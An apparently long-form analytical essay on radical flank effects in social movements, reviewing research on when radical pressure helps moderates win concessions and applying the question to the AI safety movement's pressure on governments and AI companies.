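# When Radical Pressure Helps Moderates: Receptive Elites, Moderate Partners and the Case of AI Safety

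## Radical flank effects and the condition of a receptive target

Most social movements contain people who disagree about how much to ask for and how hard to push. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the change that a movement's radicals cause in the standing or success of its moderates. The effect can be positive, if radicals alarm the movement's target (the government, official or company it wants something from) so much that the target turns to the moderates for a settlement, or negative, if they bring repression and public anger down on the whole movement. When radicals frighten a target, under what conditions do moderates get more than they would have got alone?

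One explanation of radical flank effects is that moderates gain only when the target of the pressure can concede, would rather concede than resist, and has someone acceptable to concede to. This explanation is less secure than its common-sense appeal suggests, partly because its parts come from research on very different subjects, such as dam licenses, terrorism and internet privacy, and partly because no evidence could disprove a careless version of it.

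### Radical demands and radical tactics

Jo Freeman introduced the term "radical flank" in a 1975 book on the American women's movement. The sociologist Herbert Haines then built a theory around it, first in a 1984 article on the funding of Black organizations and then in his book *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970* (1988). In the book, he argued that the growth of Black radicalism had made the mainstream organizations more successful, whereas many people believed that Black militants had mainly provoked a white backlash.

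Haines later defined radical flank effects more broadly. His 2013 encyclopedia entry, *Radical Flank Effects*, describes them as interactive processes that involve a movement's radicals, its moderates and third parties outside it, and that help or harm the moderates' reputation and effectiveness. Whether a group counts as radical depends on how much legitimacy those outsiders see in its objectives, rhetoric and tactics. A group can therefore gain or lose the label without changing. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the oldest of the large civil rights organizations, once looked radical to much of white America. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of Haines's book, points out that the major federal laws of the 1960s met old NAACP demands, such as integrated schools and a protected right to vote. By then those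 demands seemed moderate because officials could compare them with more drastic ones.

"Radical" also describes several traits that can vary separately. In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015), Chenoweth and Schock sort earlier research by three criteria: a group's methods, the extent of the change it seeks, and its rhetoric and attitude to compromise. The 106 campaigns they studied wanted to bring down a government, secede or expel an occupier, which is about as radical as a demand can be, but relied overwhelmingly on unarmed methods. Conversely, a group may want only better conditions on farms and still block traffic or threaten meat producers to get them.

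Radical tactics harm a target immediately, through blocked offices or bad publicity, whereas a radical demand does no harm until someone can enforce it. Even before then, it changes how the target sees smaller demands.

Chenoweth and Schock attribute negative effects to repression that falls on all challengers, lower participation, the discrediting of everyone who opposes the government, and the loss of outside supporters. Across their 106 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, they found no positive effect of armed groups on the success of unarmed campaigns. They did find an indirect negative effect, because fewer people took part where armed groups were active, and campaigns with fewer participants succeeded less often. They also cite William Gamson's study of 53 American challenging groups between 1800 and 1945, in which the presence of more militant organizations did not make the less militant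 ones more likely to succeed.

Those results are a serious reason for caution about generalizing from the civil rights movement, but they bear less directly on concessions. Chenoweth and Schock counted a campaign as successful only if it achieved all its stated aims, so the partial concessions that moderates usually win would be classed as failures.

### Sympathy, money and concessions

Radicals can help moderates by three routes, and evidence for one of them is often taken as evidence for another.

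Researchers have tested radical flank effects most carefully on public sympathy. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate. Participants first read about one group in the movement, whose demands and tactics the researchers varied independently. In the animal rights version, this group sought either kinder farming or an end to all use of animals, and it either held peaceful marches or doused delivery trucks in blood and entrails. All participants then read the same description of a moderate group. Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderate group, from 69.3 to 73.2 points in the climate experiment. Radical demands did not raise support. The moderate group seemed less extreme next to people who damage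 property, and participants identified with it more.

The gain is small, and Simpson and colleagues warn that their design may favor it, since participants encountered the two groups within minutes of each other. Results outside their experiments are mixed. The Climate Emergency Fund, in *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), cites polling by Ostarek and colleagues before and after a wave of protest by the British group Just Stop Oil in 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more conventional environmental group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. The fund finances disruptive climate activism, so it has an interest in this finding. But in the experiments behind *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, people who learned of extreme climate protests showed no greater support for a more moderate group, and their support for climate policies such as a carbon tax fell.

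Haines himself measured the route through third-party money by tracking the outside income of seven civil rights organizations, although his figures have large gaps. Income is also an awkward measure because moderates could win more from companies while their own income fell, if donors saw that radicals were helping them. Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, modeled a cooperative activist group, a confrontational one and two companies, and had participants play the roles online. Donors who understood that threats from the confrontational group strengthened the cooperative group's bargaining position moved money from the cooperative group to the confrontational one.

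That leaves concessions by the target, which the opening question is about. Radicals create a crisis, or threaten or demand something costly, and the target settles with the moderates to escape the crisis or avoid the greater cost. This is called a preemptive concession. Chenoweth and Schock mention an early example from research on American labor, in which collective bargaining and the eight-hour day became negotiable only after more radical socialist unions had organized. Another example comes from Texas, where women campaigned for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. McCammon, Bergner and Arch argue in *Are You One of Those Women?* (2015) that conflict inside the movement helped, because moderates could appeal to politicians by publicly distancing themselves from radicals.

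A target can make such a concession without liking the moderates any better, and without any change in public opinion. In the game that Baron and colleagues designed, the cooperative group could endorse only one of two companies, and the other then faced a damaging campaign by the confrontational group. The companies offered more for the endorsement when the threatened harm was greater, while the players' perceptions and attitudes had little effect on this competition. Because the researchers set the payoffs, the game cannot show how real managers value a threat, but it does show that the concession route can work without the sympathy route. Sympathy can also grow without producing a concession, since a few points of extra support for Friends of the Earth do not oblige any minister to act.

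### What the explanation claims

In a form that evidence could contradict, the claim is that radical pressure brings moderates concessions only if all of the following hold:

- Capacity: the target can grant what the moderates ask.
- Willingness: the target prefers a deal to simply refusing, and to repressing the movement.
- A moderate partner: there is a person or organization that the target will deal with, that asks for something the target can grant, and whose agreement is worth having.

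A target is receptive when it has both the capacity and the willingness to act. Radical pressure should produce nothing if a receptive target has no moderate partner to deal with, or if an excellent moderate partner faces a target that cannot act.

The best direct evidence on capacity comes from hydroelectric power. Grandy and Hiatt (2023), in *The Radical Flank Revisited*, followed 778 applications for American dam and turbine licenses between 1987 and 2019. The average application took 1,695 days. Environmental groups opposed many of them through protests or formal objections. Grandy and Hiatt measured each state's regulatory discretion, meaning how much freedom its regulators had to interpret the law, by counting and weighting the state laws that protect private property from regulation. Simpson and Grandy (2024), in *The Business and Politics of Radical Protest*, report that where regulators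 had wide discretion, the combination of protests and formal objections slowed licensing by 90%, or 1,526 days. The same combination made licensing 33% faster where regulators had little discretion.

Protesters helped moderates only where regulators had wide discretion. Those regulators could ignore formal objections, and objections from moderates alone did not slow them down. Regulators with little discretion had to work through every objection they received, so moderates delayed them on their own. When protesters joined in, these regulators moved faster instead.

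Discretion may give regulators a reason to concede as well as the capacity to do so, though. Grandy and Hiatt explain their findings largely in terms of blame. A regulator who is free to decide is answerable for the decision, and protest threatens the agency's reputation. A regulator who merely applies the statute can point to the legislators who wrote it, and legislators can treat the whole movement as extremists. The study shows that regulators with room to concede respond differently from those without it, but it does not separate the effect of being able to concede from the effect of having a reason to.

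Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch (2019), in *Better the Devil You Know?*, argue that a government may be willing to accept a deal with a peaceful movement as the lesser evil when terrorist attacks at the movement's fringe threaten to escalate. Governments usually respond with repression first, and the deal may never come if repression remains attractive. Robnett, Glasser and Trammell (2015), in *Waves of Contention*, found that a radical flank had no positive effect before or at the peak of a protest wave when the state was repressing heavily.

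Several scholars propose a version of the partner condition. Grandy and Hiatt argue that radicals make poor negotiating partners because their tactics are disruptive and they typically ask for more than an agency can give. Baron and colleagues argue that a company gains protection by working with a cooperative group. For Belgioioso and colleagues, the partner must also keep the movement's supporters from drifting to the violent fringe, because otherwise a government gains little from a settlement. In their data on nonviolent campaigns from 1946 to 2006, campaigns that faced fringe terrorism were more likely to make substantial gains if they had a hierarchy and a central leadership.

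A 2002 conference paper by the political scientist Devashree Gupta comes closest to stating the full three-part claim. *Harmony in Discord*, a bachelor's thesis (Rooney, 2024), summarizes the paper and applies it to the civil rights movement. Gupta lists five variables: whether the movement is divided, whether outsiders notice the division, how well the moderates can set themselves apart from the radicals, how vulnerable the government or company is, and how costly the concessions are. The variables about division and distance cover much of what it takes to have a moderate partner, while vulnerability and cost bear on willingness. The list has no separate variable for capacity or for the partner's power to hold its supporters to an agreement. The three-part claim is therefore a synthesis of parts proposed by different scholars, none of whom tested the whole.

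The word "only" makes the claim harder to test. A case in which radicals helped and all the conditions held gives it little support, since the conditions may have been present in failures too. Rooney's choice of the civil rights movement has this weakness, because she picked it as a known positive case. Cases where one condition was missing are more informative, which is why the low-discretion states in the dam study are so useful. The claim would be seriously weakened if moderates gained from radical pressure on targets that could repress the movement with few consequences, or through an organization that could promise nothing on its supporters' behalf.

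The other difficulty is circularity. If a government is called receptive because it gave way, the explanation fits every outcome. Receptivity has to be judged from facts from before the concession, such as who had the legal authority to decide, how much refusal was harming the government, and whether repression was available. Even then, a receptive target might have conceded to the moderates without any radicals, in which case the radicals deserve no credit. Only cases in which moderates alone had failed or would have failed are evidence that radicals helped.

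### Why AI is a hard case

The AI safety movement wants to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, and its demands range from outside testing of AI models to a halt in their development. Its main targets are governments and frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models. These targets have a reason to refuse that hardly arises with dams. A state regulator who delays a dam's license does not risk losing the river to another state. But a company that slows its research may lose customers, staff and investors to competitors that do not, and a government that restrains its companies may fear that a rival country will take the lead. This expected loss is race pressure, and it means that how much a target loses by conceding depends on what others do, which neither the target nor the moderates control. Managers might have full authority to slow down, and might privately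 want to, but still refuse because they expect everyone else to carry on. Campaigners who want AI development halted but keep to petitions and lawful marches are radical in their demands but not in their tactics. Simpson and colleagues measured a gain in sympathy for moderates that came from radical tactics, so their experiments do not show whether an extreme demand alone can make a company or a government more willing to negotiate.

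## When governments are open to protest: divided elites, allies and repression

Social movement researchers use the term "political opportunity structure" for the features of a political system that make protest more or less likely to succeed, such as divided elites and influential allies. These features are a starting point for judging a government's receptivity before it concedes, because many of them are on the public record, such as who holds office and by what margin, which officials have authority over which decisions, and how the police treated earlier protests.

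### From open cities to a checklist

The political scientist Peter Eisinger was the first to use the idea explicitly, in a 1973 article comparing American cities. Its working-paper version, *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities*, draws on newspaper accounts of 120 protest incidents in 43 cities over six months of 1968. Eisinger found that protest was most frequent and most intense in cities that mixed open and closed features. As Meyer and Minkoff (2004) summarize the reasoning in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, the most open cities headed off protest by giving people conventional ways to pursue their grievances, while the most closed ones repressed or discouraged dissent until none emerged.

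In 1986, Herbert Kitschelt added the state's capacity to Eisinger's openness. Doug McAdam had already followed a single movement over time in his 1982 book on Black protest in the United States. He traced the movement's rise to changes that activists had not planned, including the collapse of the cotton economy, Black migration, Black voters' shift to the Democratic Party and a decline in lynchings. Sidney Tarrow later gave the most widely used definition of political opportunities. He defined them as fairly consistent features of the political environment, not necessarily formal or permanent, that encourage people to act together by changing their expectations of success.

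In 1996 McAdam listed four dimensions of political opportunity that he thought most scholars could accept: how open institutions are, how stable elite alignments are, whether the movement has elite allies, and how able and inclined the state is to repress. The list has five parts if shifting alignments and open divisions among elites are counted separately.

Most of this research explains why people protest, not why governments concede. Meyer and Minkoff warn that scholars often confuse the two because protest and concessions rose together in the best-known cases, the civil rights and women's movements. American campaigners against nuclear weapons, by contrast, won their widest support when government policy was most hostile and the normal routes to influence seemed closed. That was also when they were least likely to get the policies they wanted. The openings that matter for radical flank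 effects are those that make concessions more likely.

### How each opening affects a government's choice

Open access means outsiders can reach decision-makers through hearings, courts, elections or public comment periods. It adds to capacity because officials can meet a demand through an existing procedure. It can also leave radicals with nothing to contribute, because moderates who are sure of a hearing may win without them. This happened in campaigns against dams in states whose regulators had to work through every objection.

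Unstable alignments mainly affect politicians' willingness to make concessions. When voters are changing parties, a politician may need a movement's supporters and lose more votes by refusing their demands. The same instability can reduce a government's capacity to deliver concessions, because a government with a thin majority may be unable to pass what it has promised.

Divisions among elites can also either help or hinder protesters. One faction may gain from a concession that another opposes, and can grant it if it controls an agency or ministry. But if the concession needs the consent of a divided legislature, many officials may support it without being able to deliver it. That possibility matters for the current divisions in Washington over AI.

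Allies may hold votes or offices that the movement lacks, and they can vouch for moderates to officials who distrust the movement. But Goodwin and Jasper (1999), in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, quote Hanspeter Kriesi's observation that a powerful ally can reduce an organization's independence, and that close working relations with the authorities can alienate part of its base. A moderate organization that has lost its base has less to offer a government in return for a concession.

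Low repression makes a government more willing to bargain, because a government that can easily clear the streets has little reason to negotiate with anybody. McAdam grouped the capacity for repression with the inclination to use it, but Goodwin and Jasper object that the two are very different. They point out that the US federal government has far more repressive capacity than it had a century ago, yet is less likely to send troops to massacre strikers. We can therefore infer little from a state's physical strength about whether it would rather repress than concede, or whether it can grant what moderates ask.

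### Can the concept absorb any success?

Goodwin and Jasper mainly object that researchers call almost anything an opportunity if, in hindsight, it seems to have helped a movement. One study of the American peace movement of the 1980s counted President Reagan's preoccupation with Central America and his administration's policy blunders as opportunities, although the movement had formed to oppose Reagan's policies. If opportunities include everything that makes collective action possible, the claim that movements need them is true by definition.

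A narrow definition avoids this problem but explains too little. Other contributors to the book containing McAdam's list had to add factors, including the legitimacy of the state and the international environment, to account for their own cases. McAdam conceded that the gay rights movement took off in 1969, just after Richard Nixon's election had made national politics less favorable to it. Even repression has no fixed effect. In Central America, indiscriminate state violence at first drew more people into opposition.

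In his reply, *Regress and Progress in the Study of Contentious Politics*, Tarrow accused Goodwin and Jasper of caricature and of trying to vanquish a rival school. The two sides were closer than that exchange suggests. Tarrow had already warned that researchers who identify opportunities only after the event will produce little more than description, and Goodwin and Jasper quoted the warning. They did not deny that political conditions matter, but they rejected the hope that a single list of conditions could explain every movement.

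Meyer and Minkoff's more useful answer is to measure openings in advance and look for opportunities that movements missed. A theory built only from successes leaves out the evidence from missed opportunities. To illustrate, they assembled yearly data on the civil rights movement from 1955 to 1985. They compared formal changes, such as Black voter registration, with signals that activists could easily see, such as the number of Black members of Congress. They took nearly all the signals from the year before the protests those signals were meant to explain.

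The results suggest that different kinds of political openness affected protest differently. Protest was more frequent under Democratic presidents, but less frequent as federal spending on the Commission on Civil Rights rose and when more Black members sat in Congress. Gains in access and policy seem to have drawn activists away from the streets. *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997* (Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone, 2003) also used annual data to answer the charge that political opportunity theory is ad hoc, and found that divided government created opportunities for protest. Both studies show that researchers can define political openings precisely enough to test claims about them. Neither result is evidence that radicals helped moderates, because both studies explain only how much protest occurred.

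Radical flank effects are also hard to test because radicals may create the political opening themselves. Disruption can split a cabinet, so a split that appears after months of disruption does not prove that the government was receptive beforehand. Goodwin and Jasper sort political conditions by how long they last and by whether movements can affect them. Constitutions, administrative structures and the state's physical capacity for repression are hard for a movement to change, so they are safer evidence of receptivity than media coverage and actual repression, which respond to what protesters do.

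### Repression as a result of radical pressure

Robnett and colleagues compared the American civil rights, animal rights and AIDS movements before, during and after a wave of protest. They found no benefit from radicals under heavy repression. Without repression, and once activism had peaked or concessions had come, both moderates and the "conservative flank" benefited from keeping their distance from the radicals. The conservative flank is their term for the organizations that have the easiest relations with officials.

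This partly supports the idea that willingness matters. Moderates may gain from distance from radicals because officials want someone else to deal with, or because the radicals have become an embarrassment. The conditions also occur together, and three movements in one country are too few to separate the effect of timing from that of repression. Robnett and colleagues add that radicals who lack formal organization appear to provoke repression. If so, radicals partly cause repression, and they may lead a government that was willing to talk to stop doing so.

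Cross-national data show a similar pattern. Tompkins (2015), in *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns*, ran regressions on primarily nonviolent movements, some of which had a violent wing pursuing the same goals. The cases came from NAVCO 2.0, a dataset that, according to *Unpacking nonviolent campaigns*, tracks 250 violent and nonviolent movements year by year from 1945 to 2006. All of them sought regime change, secession or the end of an occupation. A violent wing made repression more likely and more severe, and fewer people mobilized after the repression, but the violent wing did not necessarily harm the campaign's overall progress.

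That last finding leaves room for partial gains, which Chenoweth and Schock excluded by counting only complete success. But it calls for caution, because Tompkins's results depend on the dataset's variables for violent flanks and repression. *Updating Nonviolent Campaigns*, which introduces the next version of the dataset, reports that the new version corrects known coding errors and describes both variables in finer detail.

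### Armed groups and maximal demands

Chenoweth and Schock's 106 campaigns are a more direct test of whether the kind of government matters. Of the 58 campaigns with no armed group alongside them, 35 (60%) succeeded, compared with 22 of the 48 (46%) that had one, a difference that could be due to chance. The success rate was 41% when the armed group had grown out of the campaign itself and 53% when the group was separate. None of these differences was statistically significant once Chenoweth and Schock controlled for other factors.

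The loss of participants was clearer. After allowing for the size of the country, campaigns with armed groups drew about 50,000 people at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for those without. Chenoweth and Schock acknowledge that causation may run the other way, since small campaigns may take up arms to make up for their lack of numbers.

They also checked whether armed groups had a different effect in more democratic countries or stronger states, and found no sign that they did. If radical pressure works on receptive governments, one might expect it to have worked better in democracies, so this result counts against that explanation, though how strongly depends on the measures. Their index of state capacity measures military capabilities, which reflect a government's ability to crush a movement more than its ability to grant a request. Few of the governments were open. The average democracy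 score was about −3 on a scale from −10 to 10, and virtually every campaign met violent repression at some point. Most importantly, a ruler can hardly preempt a demand for his removal by granting moderates a smaller version of it, although he may offer elections or reforms.

Their four case studies give more detail on allies and divided elites. In the Philippines, a communist insurgency was already under way when an unarmed movement rose against the dictator Ferdinand Marcos in 1983. The insurgency probably made the unarmed opposition more attractive to the Filipino elite and middle class, and to US officials who feared a communist victory. The State Department cultivated the democratic opposition, the Catholic Church turned against the regime, and Marcos fell in 1986. In Burma, armed rebels had been fighting for decades when mass protests broke out in the cities in 1988. But the regime was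 isolated, and the governments closest to it, Thailand, Japan and China, kept supporting it. The regime used the insurgencies to justify a massacre of unarmed protesters.

The contrast fits the idea that a frightening alternative helps moderates when powerful people are free to change sides. But these are only two cases, and Chenoweth and Schock trace the Philippine crisis to Marcos's corruption and to mass noncooperation. They do not credit the insurgents with the outcome, and judge that the insurgency's helpful and harmful effects may have canceled out. In Burma they find a weak negative effect.

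In South Africa, violence in the 1950s and the turn to armed struggle in the early 1960s helped the government destroy the movement against apartheid. Between 1983 and 1994, however, the armed struggle had a weak positive effect. By then boycotts and sanctions had turned business owners against the state. The movement had done much to cause this split among elites, so the split is not independent evidence that the government had been receptive all along.

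### Regulators with room to decide

The dam study by Grandy and Hiatt avoids several of these problems. The protests targeted regulators who could delay a project or attach conditions to it without surrendering power, and the rules that limited those regulators came from legislation, not from the protests.

American hydroelectric plants need a federal license. The Clean Water Act of 1972 lets each state certify whether a plant meets the state's water standards, so a state can hold up a license by withholding the certificate, or add its own requirements. California and New York use this power, while Kansas and Indiana have passed laws that stop their regulators from going beyond the federal rules. Grandy and Hiatt's index of discretion covers 20 kinds of property rights law.

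They counted formal objections by environmental activists as moderate tactics and protests reported in newspapers as radical ones. A protest counted if it concerned the same waterway and had taken place in the previous three years. About 12% of the applications faced both at some point. The statistical model estimates the logarithm of the time until approval:

log(*t*) = *Xβ* + *z*

Here *t* is the waiting time, *X* stands for the characteristics of the application and its surroundings, *β* for their estimated effects and *z* for random variation. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives a multiplier for the waiting time. For the combination of protests and objections, the coefficient was 0.641 in states with high discretion, which gives a multiplier of about 1.9, or the 90% delay described earlier. In states with low discretion it was −0.401, which gives a multiplier of about 0.67,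 or the 33% acceleration.

Across all states, the coefficient was 0.286 with a standard error of 0.280, too imprecise to distinguish from zero, even though the combination had opposite effects in the two groups. Null results from broad samples are therefore weaker evidence against radical flank effects than they appear, unless the researchers also separated the targets by a factor relevant to whether they concede.

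Discretion is the closest measure of a target's capacity to concede in any of this research because it concerns what officials may grant, not how a country is governed or how much military force it has. Grandy and Hiatt took it from statutes instead of inferring it from outcomes, and it varies among states while the industry and the federal licensing system stay the same. A second measure gave a similar pattern: protests and objections together slowed licensing where few state agencies shared responsibility for it and sped it up where many did. An agency that shares a decision has less power over it but can also blame the others, so this measure does not separate capacity from willingness any better than the original index.

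The low-discretion result also implies that radical pressure on a regulator without capacity should leave moderates worse off. If capacity were merely required for such pressure to help them, its absence would only make the pressure ineffective.

States that pass many property rights laws may differ in other ways that affect how officials treat protesters, and those differences could explain the results. Grandy and Hiatt controlled for the governing party, environmental voting records and the intensity of regulation, and a further analysis that removed fixed differences between states gave consistent results. They found no sign in press releases or license files that the groups filing objections were organizing the protests. Protesters tended to demand that regulators reject or remove dams, while objectors asked for protection of the river, so the study cannot separate the effect of the tactics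 from that of the demands.

Grandy and Hiatt also measured delay rather than what environmental groups obtained. A four-year delay is expensive for a developer and may reflect regulators' efforts to satisfy those groups, but regulators eventually licensed 88% of the projects, and only 5% of applications ended in rejection or withdrawal.

The dam regulators could respond to protest by delaying a decision on an application, but a movement that wants a new national law needs officials to act. It usually also needs several institutions to agree, and each can blame the others for failure. Legislators have the most discretion, since they write the rules that bind regulators. Yet Grandy and Hiatt expect protest to influence legislators less than it influences regulators with wide discretion, partly because activists are a small part of the electorate. Their data include no legislative votes, so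 they can't test this.

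## Why a target under pressure concedes to moderates

A government or company that is free to concede still needs a reason to do so. Radicals can give it a reason to concede preemptively by imposing a loss on it or convincing it that one is coming. The target can then refuse everybody and bear the loss, repress the movement, settle with the moderates, or grant the radical demand. The moderates' demand hasn't changed, and meeting it would harm the target no more than before. If each of the other three options would now harm the target more than that, it settles with the moderates.

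### Concession costs and disruption costs

The political scientist Joseph Luders built a theory of movement success around two of these costs. Luders (2010), in the conclusion of *The Civil Rights Movement and the Logic of Social Change*, argues that their relative size generally predicts how a target will respond. Disruption costs are the losses that a movement causes, directly or indirectly, while the target holds out. Concession costs are the losses that a target suffers, or expects to suffer, from granting a demand. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, set out the four types of target that follow:

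| | Low concession costs | High concession costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption costs** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: opposes the movement firmly |
| **High disruption costs** | Accommodator: concedes | Vacillator: switches between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

Radicals push a target from the top row to the bottom row. This wins over a conformer, but it turns a resister into a vacillator, which may offer talks one week and send in the police the next. Moderates can move a target from the right-hand column to the left by asking for something easier to concede. Luders estimates the costs separately for each demand, so the same government can be a vacillator on the radicals' demands and an accommodator on the moderates'.

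A target's dislike of a demand is a poor guide to how much it would lose by conceding. In *The Calculus of Compromise*, a chapter of the same book, Luders argues that most white southerners preferred segregation but gained little from it, economically or politically. Relatively few of them organized to defend it, and segregation was easier to defeat than one would expect from their opinions.

Klein and Regan (2018), in *Dynamics of political protests*, tested how governments' responses to protests varied with the two costs, using protests in many countries between 1990 and 2014. Governments tended to accommodate protesters who imposed high disruption costs and to coerce those who imposed high concession costs. This fits Luders's scheme, but Klein and Regan counted protesters' violence toward concession costs, whereas under Luders's definitions it would count toward disruption costs. Their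 result therefore gives little evidence about whether violent radicals help moderates.

### Northern Ireland in 1968

Turner and De Fazio used cabinet papers and letters to trace how one government weighed these costs. Northern Ireland had its own Unionist government at Stormont, subject to the British government in London. A civil rights movement's demands included letting every adult vote in local elections, where the right to vote depended on paying property rates. On October 5, 1968, police with batons charged a civil rights march in Derry in front of an Irish television crew. By November the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, was threatening to cut off Stormont's money and impose universal suffrage himself.

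Both refusing and conceding would now hurt the government. Conceding was dangerous because the government depended on loyalist voters, who opposed the reform, and ministers feared loyalist violence. They behaved like vacillators. On November 13 the home affairs minister, William Craig, banned most marches in Derry for a month, with an exception that protected loyalist parades. On November 22 the prime minister, Terence O'Neill, announced a Five-Point Plan that covered housing and complaints against officials and abolished the extra votes held by companies, but left out universal suffrage.

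Two days earlier, the government's chief whip had warned the cabinet that a reform package that left out the franchise would not end the agitation or relieve the pressure. He was partly right, since the moderate Northern Ireland Civil Rights Association called a truce but People's Democracy, a more radical group that students had founded in October, planned another march. O'Neill resigned a few months later.

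The case is better evidence of how ministers weigh costs than of a radical flank effect, because the moderate association had itself supported the Derry march and much of the pressure on Stormont came from London. The theory also has trouble explaining Craig, who faced much the same costs as his colleagues but resisted throughout and lost his post as a result. Turner and De Fazio conclude that a theory of targets must include emotional and ideological costs. They also consider the simpler explanation that Craig was building a following among loyalists outside the government. Adding emotional costs makes the theory more realistic, but it also makes circular explanations easier.

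### An illustrative example

The chief whip had spotted a cost that the four types leave out, which is the pressure that remains after a deal. Let *D* be the cost of refusing, *C* the cost of the moderate demand and *R* the pressure left after a deal. The target concedes if

*C* + *R* < *D*

The numbers below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that granting the radical demand would cost more than 12, and that repression would cost more than 12 in every row except the last.

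| Situation | *D* | *C* | *R* | Total cost of a deal | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates alone | 4 | 6 | 1 | 7 | Refuse |
| Moderates and radicals | 12 | 6 | 3 | 9 | Concede |
| The moderate demand costs more | 12 | 15 | 3 | 18 | Refuse |
| Pressure continues after the deal | 12 | 6 | 8 | 14 | Refuse |
| Conceding invites new demands worth 5 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 14 | Refuse |
| Repression costs only 7 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 9 | Repress |

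The first two rows show the positive radical flank effect. Rearranging the inequality gives *C* < *D* − *R*, so *D* − *R* is the limit on what the target will give up for a deal. The limit was 3 with moderates alone, and radicals raised it to 9 because they added 8 to the cost of refusing but only 2 to the pressure left after a deal. If they had added 8 to both, the limit would have stayed at 3. A demand costing 2 is below that limit, so it would have succeeded without radicals.

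The other rows show four ways the deal can fail. *C* may rise to 15 because the moderates see the target in trouble and ask for more, or because someone else will punish the target for conceding, as loyalists threatened to do in Northern Ireland. Race pressure can also raise *C* for an AI company.

*R* may stay at 8 because the protesters reject the deal. In Algeria in 2019, mass protests continued after President Abdelaziz Bouteflika gave up his plan to seek a fifth term. Moderates lower *R* if they can persuade people to stop protesting.

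New demands worth 5 raise the total cost of the deal to 14. The deal was saving the target only 3, so any new demands worth more than that would have led the target to reject it.

If repression costs 7, radical pressure leads a target that would have ignored moderates on their own to repress the movement. Moderates could avoid this by asking for less, because with a demand that costs under 4, a deal would cost the target less than repression.

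### Concessions that outlast the threat

The radicals' threat may be temporary, while the moderates want something that lasts. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) built a formal model around this difficulty to explain why the elites of nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. They argue that the elites feared revolution and could not prevent it with promises.

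In the model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. Revolution destroys part of the economy, and in most periods it is not worth attempting. In any given period there is a probability *q* that it becomes a serious threat. The rich can respond by taxing themselves and paying the poor, but everybody knows that the payments will stop when the threat passes. If the poor get the vote, they set the taxes themselves from then on. For a poor person facing that choice, even the most generous payments compare with the vote as follows:

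value of payments = value of the vote − *β*(1 − *q*)*T* / (1 − *β*)

Here *T* is the most that redistribution can give a poor person in one period, and *β*, a number between 0 and 1, is how much people care about the next period relative to this one. The subtracted term is the value of the payments the rich will skip in quiet times. If *q* is 1, the threat never goes away, the rich never skip a payment, and the promise is worth as much to the poor as the vote. If *q* is low enough, the poor would rather revolt than accept the promise, so the rich have to extend the vote.

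Rare threats therefore lead to lasting reform, while frequent threats lead to temporary payments. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, created a welfare state without extending the franchise, while Britain and France extended it. The exact threshold is less certain than the reasoning behind it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected the paper, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on that correction, identifies the corrected part as the result about lasting reform and temporary payments.

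Britain's electoral reforms are the closest historical parallel to a preemptive concession. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced reform in 1831 after years of riots, told parliament that nobody was more opposed than he was to universal suffrage, annual parliaments and the secret ballot. "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow," he said. The act of 1832 enlarged the electorate to 813,000 but left some 23 million people without a vote. In the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote to better-off workers, but the House of Commons felt no threat and was largely hostile. Parliament passed a larger reform in 1867, after a sharp economic downturn and riots in London's Hyde Park. The failures of the 1850s suggest that reformers could get little without a crisis, although other things had also changed by 1867.

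The model leaves out moderates because it treats all poor people as a single player. Acemoglu and Robinson note that giving the vote to only some of them would either amount to full democracy or do nothing to make the elite's promises believable. Yet the 1832 act gave the vote to only a minority. In a later version of the theory from 2006, the elite can sometimes end the threat by giving the vote to the middle class alone, which is much closer to a deal with moderates.

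The target, by contrast, has an incentive to make promises it can take back. In de Vogel and Sun's model of protest in autocracies, moderates value a promise of reform for its own sake, while radicals value only reforms that the ruler carries out. After a promise, some moderates go home, and the radicals then give up because too few people are left to force the ruler to keep his word. In the terms of the worked example, the ruler has lowered *R* without incurring *C*. Moderates who bargain during a passing crisis therefore have good reason to ask for something hard to reverse, such as a law or a vote, even if the target would offer more in a form it can withdraw.

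The target also needs assurances from the movement. *Shared Terrains* (Macías Medellín 2020), a master's thesis on campaigns for goals such as regime change, argues that a ruler considers both what he stands to lose by holding out and whether the people he deals with will keep their promises. Radicals increase what he stands to lose, while moderates can offer the assurance, but only if they don't coordinate with the radicals. The thesis covers campaigns from 1955 to 2013 and, unlike the study by Chenoweth and Schock, counts even mild concessions as successes. Campaigns in which moderates and violent radicals both took part without coordinating succeeded more often than purely violent ones, but no more often than campaigns in which the two groups coordinated. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that separation reassures rulers.

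### How often rulers make such deals

Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, checked this and other theories against 270 cases of democratization between 1800 and 2015. Unrest came before 75% to 84% of them, depending on how he defined democratization. But Acemoglu and Robinson's full story, in which an elite shares power to make its promises believable and so prevents a revolution, probably fit only about 5%. One of these was Belgium in 1848, where a Liberal government alarmed by food riots and socialist agitation gave the vote to more of the middle class and so split it from the radicals.

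Far more often, rulers were trying to keep power and misjudged how to do it. Treisman found at least one significant mistake behind about three-quarters of the cases:

- Rulers refused a timely compromise that would probably have divided or calmed the opposition in 9% to 15% of cases.
- They made concessions that strengthened the opposition in 8% to 12%.
- They used repression that backfired in 16% to 29%.

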